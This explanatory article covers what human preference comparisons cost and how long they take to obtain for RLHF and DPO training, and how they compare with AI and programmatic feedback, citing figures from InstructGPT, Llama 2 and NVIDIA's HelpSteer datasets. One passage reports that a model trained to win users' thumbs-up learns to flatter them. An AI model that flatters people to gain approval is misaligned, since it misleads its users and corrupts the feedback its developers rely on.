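# The cost of human preference data and API-based AI feedback in training instruction-tuned models

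## What is preference data, and who can supply it?

Preference data consists of comparisons, also called preference pairs. Each contains a prompt (the request a user sends to a language model), two answers to it, and a judgement of which answer is better. Developers use this data to turn a raw language model into an instruction-tuned model, one that does what its users ask, like the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The practice became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, because at first only people gave the judgements. Developers now also use judgements from other language models and from ordinary programs. The source of the judgements largely determines what the data costs and how soon it arrives, and often what the developer may do with it.

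### One prompt, from start to finish

A developer first pretrains a language model to predict the next token, a word or a fragment of a word, over an enormous body of text. The pretrained model writes fluent English, but it only continues the text it is given. If the prompt is "Write a two-sentence apology to a customer whose parcel is late," the model may well continue with three more customer-service exercises, as if the prompt came from a worksheet.

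So the developer next collects example answers and trains the model to imitate them, a step called supervised fine-tuning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the examples, and the training set for this step contained about 13,000 prompts. After this step, the model does write an apology, but the quality is uneven.

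The developer can have the model answer the same prompt twice and get different answers, because the model picks its words partly at random. Suppose answer A apologises and gives a new delivery date, while answer B apologises and blames the courier. A labeller picks A, and that choice is one comparison. OpenAI collected more comparisons per session by asking labellers to rank between four and nine answers; a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. The developer then updates the model to make answers like A more likely and answers like B less likely, and can repeat the process with new answers from the updated model.

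The gain was large enough to make the method standard. OpenAI's labellers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters but had not had this further training.

### How a choice becomes a number

"A is better than B" is hard to do arithmetic with. The usual remedy is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns every answer a score r, the reward, and ties the scores to the choices people make:

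P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If A has a reward of 1.5 and B a reward of 0.5, the difference is 1 and the sigmoid of 1 is 0.73, so the formula predicts that A wins 73% of the time. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change the prediction, because it depends only on the difference.

In training, the developer knows the labellers' choices but not the rewards, and looks for rewards that make those choices probable under the formula. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the labeller's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B. Training lowers the average penalty over the dataset.

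A single score per answer is a strong simplification. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has written a textbook on RLHF, objects in his lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* that one number has to represent honesty, tone, length, taste and more. He adds that people's preferences change with context and can even be circular, so that someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Researchers still use the formula because it is easy to optimise.

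Developers use preference data in two main ways. In the older one, they train a separate reward model on it, which is a language model altered to output one number instead of text. The model being trained then writes an answer, the reward model scores it in place of a human labeller, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model towards higher scores. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, since the reward model is reliable only for answers resembling those it was trained on. The reward model can also score answers to prompts that people haven't labelled. None of the 31,000 prompts that OpenAI used in the reinforcement learning stage had human labels.

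The other way is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, devised to do without the reward model. They showed that the model's own probabilities can serve as the reward:

r(answer) = β × log(probability under the model now / probability under the starting model)

Here β is a constant that sets how strictly the model must stay near its starting point. (The full expression has one more term, but it depends only on the prompt and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other.) If β is 0.1 and training has so far doubled the probability of A and halved that of B, the difference in reward is 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives A a 53% chance of winning. Because the labeller chose A, training keeps raising A's probability relative to B's, and it makes the largest adjustments for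 pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. DPO still needs a fixed file of comparisons, but it generates no new answers during training, which makes it simpler and cheaper to run.

### Judging is usually easier than writing

The common reason for collecting choices between answers, instead of having people write more good ones, is that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations (Rafailov and colleagues). Lambert says in the textbook chapter *Preference Data* that both people and models can tell a good answer from a bad one long before they can produce a good one.

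Meta came to this view while building a chat model, as its report *Llama 2* (2023) explains. The team inspected 180 examples by hand and found that the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as those its annotators had written. It stopped buying written answers at 27,540 and switched to comparisons, collecting more than 1.4 million. 180 examples is a small sample, but the reasoning is sound. Annotators' writing varies in quality, and a model that imitates it learns from the weak answers as well as the good ones. Imitation also limits the model to the skill of the best writer on the team, whereas annotators who compare answers can recognise one that is better than any they could have written.

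The advantage shrinks when two answers are close. Meta asked its annotators how much better the chosen answer was. Its helpfulness reward model scored the chosen answer higher in 80.7% of pairs marked "significantly better", but in only 54.7% of those marked "negligibly better" or "unsure", close to the 50% expected by chance. Lambert also points out that both answers may be wrong, in which case the label records only which was less wrong.

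### Comparisons age

After a few rounds of training, the model's apologies no longer blame the courier. The comparison that corrected this is still true, but the model no longer makes that mistake. The developer now needs choices between two decent apologies, and the old file holds few of those. A reward model trained on the old file has a similar problem, because it has to score answers unlike any in that file.

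For this reason developers prize on-policy data, in which the answers come from the model being trained (the "policy" in reinforcement learning terms). Strictly, data is on-policy only if the answers used for each update come from the model as it is at that moment. With preference data, people use the term more loosely to include answers from a recent version of the model or a closely related one.

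Researchers have worried about preference data going out of date almost since the method began. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an experiment that kept collecting human labels during training and retrained the reward model 19 times. The new labels mattered for summarising text but made little difference for simpler style tasks. For *Llama 2*, Meta collected human judgements weekly and gathered new comparisons on the latest version of the model before each round of tuning, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly without them.

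*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) shows how far a reward model's accuracy can fall on newer comparisons. It describes another Meta project, a chat model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. A reward model trained on comparisons up to 23 September 2024 picked the answer that annotators preferred 72.5% of the time on the September batch. On the October, November and December batches, its accuracy was 57.2%, 55.8% and 57.5%, where guessing would give 50%. After the team added the October comparisons to the training data, accuracy on that batch rose to 72.1%. The product and its users' conversations also changed over those months, so the drop overstates the effect of a new model version alone. A reward model trained on all four batches scored between 73.5% and 75.4% on each of them, so the old comparisons did no harm.

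Training on answers from other models can fail in much the same way. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024), a lesser-known paper, reports a reward model trained on answers from GPT-4, Llama, Mistral and others. On pairs of answers from the model its developers wanted to train, the reward model agreed with human assessors 56% of the time.

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) gives the usual advice, which is to use answers written by the model being trained, but there are exceptions. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), a lightly tuned Mistral model learned more from pairs written by a much stronger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, than from its own. Two models that had already gone through instruction tuning learned more from their own answers. That fits *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), which links the right kind of data to the stage of training.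 The task also seems to matter. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) finds that on-policy data helps mostly where answers are objectively right or wrong, as in mathematics, and makes little difference in creative writing. A developer starting from a raw model can therefore benefit a good deal from someone else's old comparisons. A developer improving an already capable model has more reason to keep buying new ones, but a supplier who takes two months may deliver judgements about a model the developer has since replaced.

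### Who gives the judgement

A developer can turn to people, to another company's model, or to its own computers.

Most people who supply preference data are paid. OpenAI found its InstructGPT labellers on the freelance marketplace Upwork and through Scale AI, a data vendor (a company that recruits and manages people to label or write training data). Users of a finished product also give judgements for free, by pressing thumbs-up or choosing between two replies, but these are hard to train on directly. Nie and colleagues noticed that users tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the model is saying flattering goodbyes, so a model trained to get more thumbs-up learns to flatter. The team kept trained annotators' judgements as its main signal.

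Feedback from another company's model comes through an API, an application programming interface: the developer's program sends text to a model on the provider's machines and receives text back. A typical request contains the prompt, both answers, and an instruction to say which is better. The provider bills by the token, which in English averages about three-quarters of a word, and it sets one price for input (everything the developer sends) and another for output (everything the model generates):

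cost of a judgement = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

Output tokens normally cost more than input tokens, because a model generates text one token at a time but can read the input all at once. In the comparisons Meta collected for *Llama 2*, an average example, made up of a conversation and one answer, ran to about 800 tokens, and an average answer to about 234. A judge has to read the conversation and both answers, which comes to roughly 1,030 input tokens per comparison before any instructions, or about 1.5 billion for all 1.4 million comparisons. The amount of output depends on what the developer asks for. A bare "A" or "B" takes about one token, while a written explanation takes hundreds. If the model reasons at length before it answers, the provider usually bills the reasoning as output too, even where the customer never sees it.

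A developer that produces feedback with its own computation pays for machines and the staff to run them, but no outside party charges it per judgement. It can use a language model as the judge, a practice called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Lambert traces the name to Anthropic's Constitutional AI in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*. An openly published model supplies API feedback when it runs on another company's servers and the developer pays by the token, and computational feedback when it runs on the developer's own machines. Some preferences can be labelled without a language model as judge. Lambert gives the prompt "Describe the ocean. Respond in all lowercase." The developer samples one answer with the second sentence and one without it, and a line of code checks for capital letters, so the label is free. No such check exists for qualities like the graciousness of an apology.

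The three sources can be compared on money, time and permission. Money covers both the price of one more judgement and the cost of setting up to receive any. Time is how long a developer waits between wanting a judgement and being able to train on it, and it matters more the faster the model changes. Permission can be limited in several ways. A vendor may turn away a small customer or forbid it to publish the data it has paid for, a model provider may forbid customers to train competing models on its model's output, and even an openly published model comes with a licence.

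## What does one human comparison cost, and why?

Most of the price of a human comparison is pay for reading. Someone has to read a prompt and two answers before choosing, and the developer pays for those minutes however easy the choice turns out to be. The developer may want a second person to read the same text as a check. A vendor may charge for finding and supervising both of them, and some of the finished work will be too poor to use. As a formula:

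cost per usable comparison = hourly pay × (minutes per judgement / 60) × judgements per comparison × (1 + overhead) / share accepted

Overhead is the vendor's margin plus the cost of management, as a fraction of pay. The division at the end spreads the cost of rejected work over the work the developer keeps. A developer that rejects one comparison in ten pays for ten for every nine it keeps. Some vendors may redo bad work at their own expense, in which case their margin already includes the cost. The formula leaves out the cost of writing prompts and generating answers.

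### A crowdworker and a dermatologist

Amazon Mechanical Turk is a website where people do small online tasks for money. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), Bansal, Dang and Grover paid workers there $18 an hour to judge answers from a language model. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators took about 57 seconds on average to read an item and choose a rating. At $18 an hour, a judgement of that length would cost about 29 cents.

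If the developer adds 20% for overhead and rejects one comparison in ten, the price becomes $0.29 × 1.2 / 0.9, or about 38 cents. With two judgements per comparison, it is 76 cents. The 20% and the one in ten are illustrative assumptions, and real projects may be far from both.

Specialists cost much more per hour. Mercor, a data vendor that recruits professionals, offers up to $45 an hour for a video editor, $150 for a poet and $250 for a dermatologist, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. Specialist questions also tend to have longer answers, which take more time to compare. Annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) took 419 seconds, or about seven minutes, to choose between two long answers to deliberately difficult requests. A dermatologist on the top rate would earn $29 in that time. With the same overhead and rejection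 rate as before, one comparison would cost about $39. If the developer rejected four in ten comparisons instead of one in ten, the cost would rise to $58.

The dermatologist example is hypothetical because it combines pay from one project with minutes from another. Mercor's $250 an hour is also the maximum dermatology rate, for work on a healthcare company's decision-support tools. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 each, which a dermatologist at the top rate would earn in 32 minutes.

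Before overhead and rejections, the dermatologist's judgement costs about a hundred times as much as the crowdworker's, because the dermatologist's pay rate is 14 times as high and the reading takes 7 times as long.

### What buyers report paying

Few buyers publish what they spend. Besides the 2023 project, Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024) reported their bill in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*. They also hired through Mechanical Turk. Lambert gives a general estimate for 2026 in his textbook.

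| Source | Published figure | Price per unit | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues, 2023 | $1,000 for 2,000 choices between two answers and 4,000 ratings of single answers | About $0.17 per judgement, choices and ratings together | Crowdworkers at $18 an hour; four workers per item; answers of about 50 words |
| Bansal and colleagues, 2024 | $720 for 2,000 comparisons | $0.36 per comparison | Crowdworkers at more than $18 an hour, after a qualification exam; two workers per item |
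| Lambert, 2026 | $1 or more, sometimes above $10 | Per piece of preference data for the lower figure, per prompt for the higher | An order of magnitude, with no breakdown |

The $1,000 in the first row paid for ratings as well as the 2,000 comparisons, so each comparison cost less than 50 cents. Choosing between two answers takes more reading than rating one, so a comparison probably cost more than the 17-cent average. If a comparison took twice as long as a rating, it cost 25 cents, and having four workers judge the same pair cost a dollar.

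The $720 is also ambiguous, because the 2,000 could count pairs or individual judgements. If it counts pairs, two workers judged each one, so each judgement cost 18 cents, which pays for 36 seconds of work at $18 an hour. If it counts judgements, each cost 36 cents, which pays for 72 seconds, and each pair cost 72 cents. Both times are plausible for short texts.

Other estimates for ordinary annotators fall in the same range. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, and *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) calculates $0.67 from per-word prices. Lambert's figures are higher, but the formula can easily produce them. A comparison that takes one person three minutes at $45 an hour costs $2.25. If two people at that rate each spend seven minutes on it, it costs over $10 before any vendor margin.

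### Reading time and supervision

The same person's judgement can cost more or less depending on the task. The evaluators in *PERSONAJUDGE* took under a minute to judge an item, but spent another four and a half to five minutes going back over it and explaining their reasoning aloud, for a total of about six minutes. At $18 an hour, this extra work raises the price of an item from 29 cents to between $1.65 and $1.85.

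When a developer is already paying annotators to read two long answers closely, it makes sense to ask for more than a choice between them, because the extra feedback can add little time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, choosing an answer and marking the liked and disliked passages in both took 455 seconds, only 9% longer than choosing alone. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages, and each rewrite gave a new pair, for an average of 10.4 pairs per item instead of one. These aren't equivalent to ten human comparisons, because most of the pairs contain an answer that no person compared with anything.

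Both sets of timings leave out breaks. *PERSONAJUDGE* subtracts idle pauses longer than 30 seconds, and the passage-marking experiment drops unusually long times. An employer that pays by the hour pays for at least some of those pauses, so multiplying the measured times by an hourly wage underestimates the cost.

Published prices also tend to omit supervision. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) bases its estimate of the cost of human preference data on an earlier project that spent at least $60,000 on crowdworkers. The estimate covers only the annotators' labour, not the work of writing instructions, checking annotations and dealing with annotators who did the job badly.

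Recruiting and managing labellers can take a lot of work, as the InstructGPT project shows. Ouyang and colleagues tested candidates on flagging sensitive text, ranking answers and writing replies to delicate prompts. To mark the tests, the researchers first labelled the same material themselves. They looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own judgements and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written replies. After hiring, they trained the labellers, revised the instructions during the project and answered questions in a shared chat room. They kept the team small partly because it is easier to stay in close contact with a few full-time people.

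Much of this cost is fixed, though quoting overhead as a percentage obscures that. If setting up a project takes $10,000 of staff time, that adds $5 to each of 2,000 comparisons but only 5 cents to each of 200,000. A small research group can therefore pay the same wages as a large laboratory and still spend much more per comparison.

A vendor takes over some of the supervision and charges for it. Mint reports that Mercor interviews applicants with an AI system and makes contractors install time-tracking software, partly because some had been using AI to do their reviewing. It also pays $250 for referring a new recruit. 科技迷M (2026), in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*, a Chinese-language feature about Mercor's workers, describes a project where contractors wrote prompts, ideal answers and lists of criteria. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed the result. The advertised pay started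 at $45 an hour, so a three-hour task would cost $135 before review. These tasks are not comparisons, but a buyer of specialist comparisons can also expect to pay for a second reader.

### What disagreement costs

A second or third reader is also the obvious remedy for unreliable judgements, and people often disagree about which answer is better. Ouyang and colleagues found that their screened labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In the 2024 Mechanical Turk project, Bansal and colleagues measured agreement of between 62% and 70%, depending on the dataset and on whether both answers responded to the same prompt.

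Take 66% as a middling figure. Suppose every pair has a right answer, and each annotator finds it with the same probability p, independently of the others. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.66

The solution above one half is p = 0.78. So under these assumptions a single judgement is wrong more than one time in five. If three people judge the pair and the majority decides, the result is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

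p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.88

Three judgements cost three times as much as one. In the worked cases above, the cost of a comparison rises from 38 cents to $1.14 for the crowdworker and from $39 to $116 for the dermatologist, and accuracy improves by ten percentage points. Five judgements would bring accuracy to 93%.

The developer can get the same majority more cheaply by asking two people first and bringing in a third only when they disagree, which happens 34% of the time. This takes 2.34 judgements on average instead of 3, and the result is identical because a third vote can't overturn two that agree. As a rough estimate, a single annotator who matches the majority's 88% accuracy and reads at the same speed as the others is therefore worth up to 2.34 times the ordinary wage, or about $42 an hour where others earn $18.

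A developer might instead discard every pair on which two annotators disagree. The remaining labels would be right 93% of the time, since p² / 0.66 = 0.93. The developer would need about three judgements for each pair kept, so the cost would be about the same as for a full panel of three, and the kept labels would be right more often. But the discarded pairs would mostly be those whose answers are close in quality, and these are the most useful for training a model that already writes decent answers.

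For training, the money may be better spent on more pairs. Information theory gives a way to compare the options. A perfectly reliable answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit of information, if both answers were equally likely beforehand. An answer that is right with probability p carries

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

which is 0.245 bits at 78% and 0.47 bits at 88%. Suppose a developer can afford 3,000 judgements. Spread over 3,000 pairs, they carry about 735 bits. Spent on three votes for each of 1,000 pairs, they yield majority labels carrying about 470. A reward model trains on the whole collection and can average out errors across similar pairs, so it doesn't need every label to be right. Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most of their comparisons, and gave cost as the reason. The arithmetic suggests that they didn't lose much by it, although they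 acknowledge that repeated labels would have shown where their contractors disagreed.

Errors in test data, however, limit what a developer can measure. Even a perfect reward model would score only 78% against single judgements that are 78% accurate, and the developer couldn't tell it from a mediocre one that had learned the annotators' habits. OpenAI's reward models predicted their training labellers' choices 72.4% of the time, almost exactly as often as those labellers agreed with each other. To measure progress beyond that point, a developer has to buy more judgements per pair or hire better annotators.

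These results depend on assumptions that fail in ways that usually make extra votes less useful. For example, pairs differ in difficulty. If 32% of pairs were so obvious that everyone got them right, and people guessed on the other 68%, two annotators would again agree 66% of the time (0.32 + 0.68 × 0.5 = 0.66). But a single judgement would also be right 66% of the time, and so would a majority of three, because combining guesses doesn't make them more accurate, so the developer would pay triple for no improvement. Real datasets probably lie somewhere between this case and the first one, and the agreement rate alone can't show where.

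Annotators also share habits. If they all tend to prefer the longer answer, they will often agree and be wrong together. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias. That favours voting, which removes independent errors but not shared ones. Shared habits also mean that high agreement can be a misleading sign of accuracy. OpenAI hired a second group of labellers without a screening test, and they agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, more than the screened group. The formula would give the unscreened group a higher accuracy, which may be correct, but they could also have had more similar tastes.

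There may also be no right answer to find. In the 2023 project, Bansal and colleagues had one group of workers score answers singly from 1 to 7 and another group choose between the same answers in pairs. The scores and choices gave different results in 58% of 500 comparisons, counting "equal" as a possible result. Some of that is noise, and some may come from differences between the groups. But people also seem to attend to different qualities when they see two answers side by side, so a larger panel could agree firmly on a preference that would reverse if the question were asked in another form.

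### Many comparisons from one reading

The rankings that Ouyang and colleagues collected, of four to nine answers each, gave them more comparisons without proportionally more reading. A ranking of K answers contains

K(K − 1) / 2 comparisons

because each of the K answers forms a pair with K − 1 others, and this counts every pair twice. Four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. Judged separately, 36 pairs would require someone to read 72 answers, with each answer coming up eight times. For the ranking, the labeller has to read only nine, apart from any rereading. The reading also served another purpose, since labellers first scored each answer from 1 to 7 and answered up to eleven yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. By contrast, *HRLAIF* (2024) prices human labels by the pair and puts the cost of a prompt with nine answers at about ¥150.

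OpenAI's paper doesn't include an hourly wage, so the figures below are invented to illustrate the saving. If a labeler earning $18 an hour takes ten minutes to rank nine answers, the ranking costs $3, or about 8 cents for each of the 36 comparisons it produces.

Those 36 comparisons give less information than 36 separate ones would, though. If the labeller puts A above B and B above C, then A must be above C, and the third comparison adds nothing. Someone comparing two answers at a time could rank all nine with at most 19 well-chosen comparisons. By that count, the $3 buys at most 19 comparisons' worth of information, at about 16 cents each. The errors are also correlated. A labeller who overlooks a serious mistake in one answer may rank it first instead of last, which makes all eight comparisons involving that answer wrong. Eight separate labellers would be unlikely to all miss the mistake.

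The researchers ran into this when they first trained the reward model on all the comparisons shuffled together as if they were unrelated. The model overfitted after a single pass through the data because that pass could use the same answer in up to eight separate updates. It had begun to memorise particular answers instead of learning what made them good. They solved the problem by putting all the comparisons from one prompt into a single update and averaging their penalties. The reward model then predicted preferences on unseen data much better, and training took less computation because the model had to process each answer only once.

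The dataset for the reward model had about 33,000 training prompts. At 6 to 36 comparisons each, that makes between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, minus the ties, which OpenAI dropped. For the same labelling bill, the cost per prompt is therefore 6 to 36 times the cost per comparison. Lambert's two figures have different units for the same reason, and a quoted price is hard to interpret unless the seller specifies whether it covers one comparison or a whole prompt.

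## Why does human preference data take weeks or months to obtain?

A developer that orders 50,000 comparisons waits weeks or months because it has to find suitable annotators, get them to apply the same standard, and collect the comparisons in rounds as the model keeps changing. The judging itself takes up little of that time. One person can judge a short comparison in about a minute, so a thousand people could in theory judge all 50,000 within an hour.

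### From contract to final batch

Lambert describes such a purchase from the buyer's side. This is one practitioner's account of a process that buyers rarely discuss in public, so the details may not hold for every buyer.

A developer that doesn't hire its own annotators first has to find a vendor. Vendors often discount the first batches to win a customer. A signed contract doesn't guarantee delivery. Lambert reports that data companies have repeatedly supplied what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

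The buyer and vendor then agree on written instructions, which have to settle many small questions before annotation starts. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA, includes the instructions that the annotators received. The instructions list about ten reasons for skipping a task, such as a request for medical advice, and define every point on a five-point scale of correctness. They also cover facts that change. For example, Spain won its fourth European Championship in football in July 2024, so annotators had to mark down an answer that gave it only three titles, unless the answer gave the date of its information.

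Meanwhile, the developer needs a running copy of its model to generate the answers, and training and testing code that can take in new data immediately. Without these, it can't tell the vendor what to change before the contract ends. Data that doesn't fit the developer's existing training setup often becomes outdated before anyone uses it.

The vendor delivers the comparisons in weekly batches. Lambert's example is a contract of about $500,000 with deliveries over six weeks, which he considers small. At one to ten dollars per comparison, roughly the range of his estimates, it would buy 50,000 to 500,000 comparisons. The first weeks go largely to calibration, in which the developer inspects a batch and points out what the annotators misunderstood, and the vendor corrects them. The developer should expect to discard a larger share of these early batches than of later ones, and hopes to see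 the data improve the model by week four or five. If the right annotators are busy for the first three weeks after the contract is signed, the wait becomes seven or eight weeks.

A team new to the work may still see no improvement. Because the contract has weeks left to run, the annotators keep judging answers from a model the team has little confidence in. Lambert thinks buyers have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons they never used in a final model.

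An earlier NVIDIA project, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), illustrates how much work calibration takes. About 1,000 annotators from Scale AI scored answers for helpfulness and four other qualities. At first, their agreement on helpfulness was 0.465 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. NVIDIA and Scale AI clarified the instructions, for example on how to score an answer to an unclear request. Reviewers checked each annotation at least twice, and Scale AI removed the work of annotators it had found unreliable. Agreement rose to 0.706. Part of the rise was automatic, because up to five people scored each answer and the team kept only the three scores that agreed best.

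NVIDIA and Scale AI excluded about half of all annotations. This roughly doubles both the price of each usable annotation and the time a fixed team of annotators needs to produce a dataset of a given size.

### Why ordering earlier doesn't help

Labelling and training have to alternate, because annotators can only judge answers from a model that already exists, and those judgements quickly become outdated, as Nie and colleagues found. Each new version of the model needs a new round of judgements, so a developer can't avoid the wait by collecting all the comparisons in advance. Hiring more people shortens the labelling in each round but doesn't reduce the number of rounds.

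*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches and used them to train five successive versions of the Llama 2 model with RLHF, an average of about three batches per version.

Meta also couldn't collect at full speed from the start. The first batch contained 5,561 comparisons and the last contained 249,356, about 45 times as many. Meta attributes the growth to new annotators joining and existing ones gaining experience. The first seven weeks, half of the collection period, produced only a fifth of the comparisons.

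The comparisons also became harder to make. Meta asked annotators for fairly simple prompts at first and more complex ones later. The average conversation, including one answer, grew from 547 tokens in the first batch to 1,008 in the last, so each judgement took more reading. As the model improved, its answers became closer in quality, and annotators marked far more pairs "negligibly better" or "unsure". Meta's reward model did little better than chance on such pairs. A developer in this position pays more for each comparison and probably gets less useful information from it.

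The annotators wrote their own prompts, and an average conversation had about four turns. In this kind of data, the conversation usually continues from the answer the annotator chose, so the developer has to keep the current model running throughout the labelling and can't send the vendor a file of finished pairs instead.

While Meta collected its own comparisons, it trained its first reward models on public datasets containing about 1.5 million comparisons in total. It kept some of this public data in the final mix because it saw no harm from it. A developer could also use the waiting time by having annotators judge one version of the model while it trains the next, if it accepts judgements that are always one version behind.

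Postponing an order is difficult too. Lambert says vendors plan their workforces weeks or months ahead, much as AI laboratories schedule large computing jobs. If a training run slips by two weeks, the annotators may not be free by then, and the developer may have to let them judge an older model instead.

Written example answers cause less trouble. They don't depend on what the current model writes, so a developer can buy them well in advance.

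Later Llama models may have followed a different schedule, but Meta has published less about them. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers align their models, describes how Meta used the Llama 2 comparisons but found no such information in the follow-up work. Wang and colleagues point out that, for Llama 3, Meta reported only a combined total of 10 million examples for fine-tuning and preference modelling.

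### Who gets served first

Vendors can recruit and organise only so many good annotators, so they choose among customers. Lambert says they favour customers with large budgets, influential brands or the potential to spend a lot later. He compares finding a vendor to getting NVIDIA's most advanced chips, where connections also help. An unknown company may struggle to get data quickly even if it can pay. The wait is longest for specialists in mathematical reasoning and coding, whom buyers have to book weeks ahead.

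A university group with $20,000 has 4% of the budget of Lambert's small contract. It can hire workers through a site like Mechanical Turk, as Bansal and colleagues did for their $720 project, but it then has to screen and supervise them itself. This is manageable for short, easy texts but much harder for advanced mathematics, where the group first has to find people who can tell which answer is right.

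Small buyers can't easily share the expense, either. Lambert warns that vendors' standard contracts often forbid customers from publishing the data they buy. Ten groups that each spend $50,000 on similar comparisons may end up with ten private datasets, when together they could have paid for Lambert's example contract. Many teams new to RLHF therefore skip human data and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models.

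### What anyone can download

Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent releases of human comparisons are NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets. HelpSteer2 contains 10,681 pairs of answers. HelpSteer3-Preference contains 40,476 comparisons, including about 8,900 on programming, 4,900 on science and mathematics, and 8,100 in languages other than English. Both licences allow commercial use if the user credits the source.

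Few small developers could have organised the larger collection. Wang and colleagues recruited more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions through two vendors, Scale AI and Translated. Science annotators needed a relevant degree, and programming annotators needed work experience. Three to five people judged each pair. The papers describe the screening and instructions in detail, which comes close to the openness Lambert finds missing, but they don't give the price.

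NVIDIA's releases also show that a vendor's ban on publication is negotiable, at least for a customer of NVIDIA's size. NVIDIA also had to sign an agreement with the French developer Mistral to publish answers from two of Mistral's models. Many of the prompts came from people's conversations with ChatGPT, and NVIDIA replaced ChatGPT's replies with text from other models.

Downloading a preference dataset takes minutes, but the judgements in it are already old. NVIDIA began annotating HelpSteer3-Preference in August 2024 and released it seven months later, in March 2025. The annotation behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* took nine months. The answers in HelpSteer3-Preference come from 17 models that were popular when annotation began, so nearly everyone who downloads it gets judgements of other developers' models rather than their own.

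Free preference data can still be very useful to a developer with no budget for annotators. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on the English comparisons and used it to improve Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which was not one of the 17 models. Its score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests, rose from 62.4 to 87.0, compared with 80.7 when they used an older NVIDIA reward model. The experiment didn't include a reward model trained on fresh comparisons of Llama's own answers, so it can't show how much better those would have been.

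### Doing without paid annotators

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes two public projects that rely on unpaid people to judge answers: OpenAssistant, which the German non-profit LAION started in 2022, and Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous models.

More than 13,500 volunteers wrote prompts, played the part of the assistant, rated messages and ranked answers for OpenAssistant, as Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues report in *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023). The published dataset contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings, and its licence allows commercial use. The project did not have to pay annotators, but it still needed computing power, which companies donated, and moderators to deal with spam and abuse. The moderators were also volunteers, and they used a "Trollboard" that ranked users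 by the complaints against them.

A project that relies on volunteers has little control over which tasks they do. OpenAssistant's volunteers wrote so many prompts that the project needed a lottery to decide which ones to continue. Of the 66,497 conversations in the dataset, 52,159 are single prompts still waiting in that lottery. The volunteers were also an unusual group. Among the 270 who responded to a survey, 89% were men, and the median age was 26.

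The rankings had a more serious weakness for RLHF, because they compared answers written by volunteers rather than by the model. The team trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train a Llama model with 30 billion parameters. The new model scored higher on some benchmarks than the version trained only to imitate examples, but lower on others, including a programming test where the score fell from 0.20 to 0.15. Kilcher and colleagues suspect that the human-written answers partly explain why they saw smaller gains than OpenAI had with InstructGPT. They planned to collect rankings of their own model's answers, but to keep those current they would have needed the volunteers to come back for every new version, just as Meta needed its paid annotators to.

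The volunteers' data worked fairly well for training a more general reward model. Wang, Dong and colleagues trained the same Llama 3 model on several open datasets and tested how often each resulting reward model picked the better of two answers. The model trained on OpenAssistant's data scored 79.1%, and the one trained on an earlier dataset that Anthropic had collected from crowdworkers scored 73.9%. The model trained on the first *HelpSteer* (2023), for which NVIDIA hired about 200 annotators through Scale AI, scored 66.1%, and the one trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8%. Paying annotators evidently doesn't ensure better data, though the datasets also differ in their prompts and in the quality of the answers.

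Arena collects judgements more simply. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks one or declares a tie. The prompts therefore reflect what visitors want to ask. But visitors can vote only on models the site offers, so a developer gets no votes on a new version until the site adds it. Even then, each vote compares that version with another model, while a developer would usually prefer comparisons between two answers from its own model for the next round of training.

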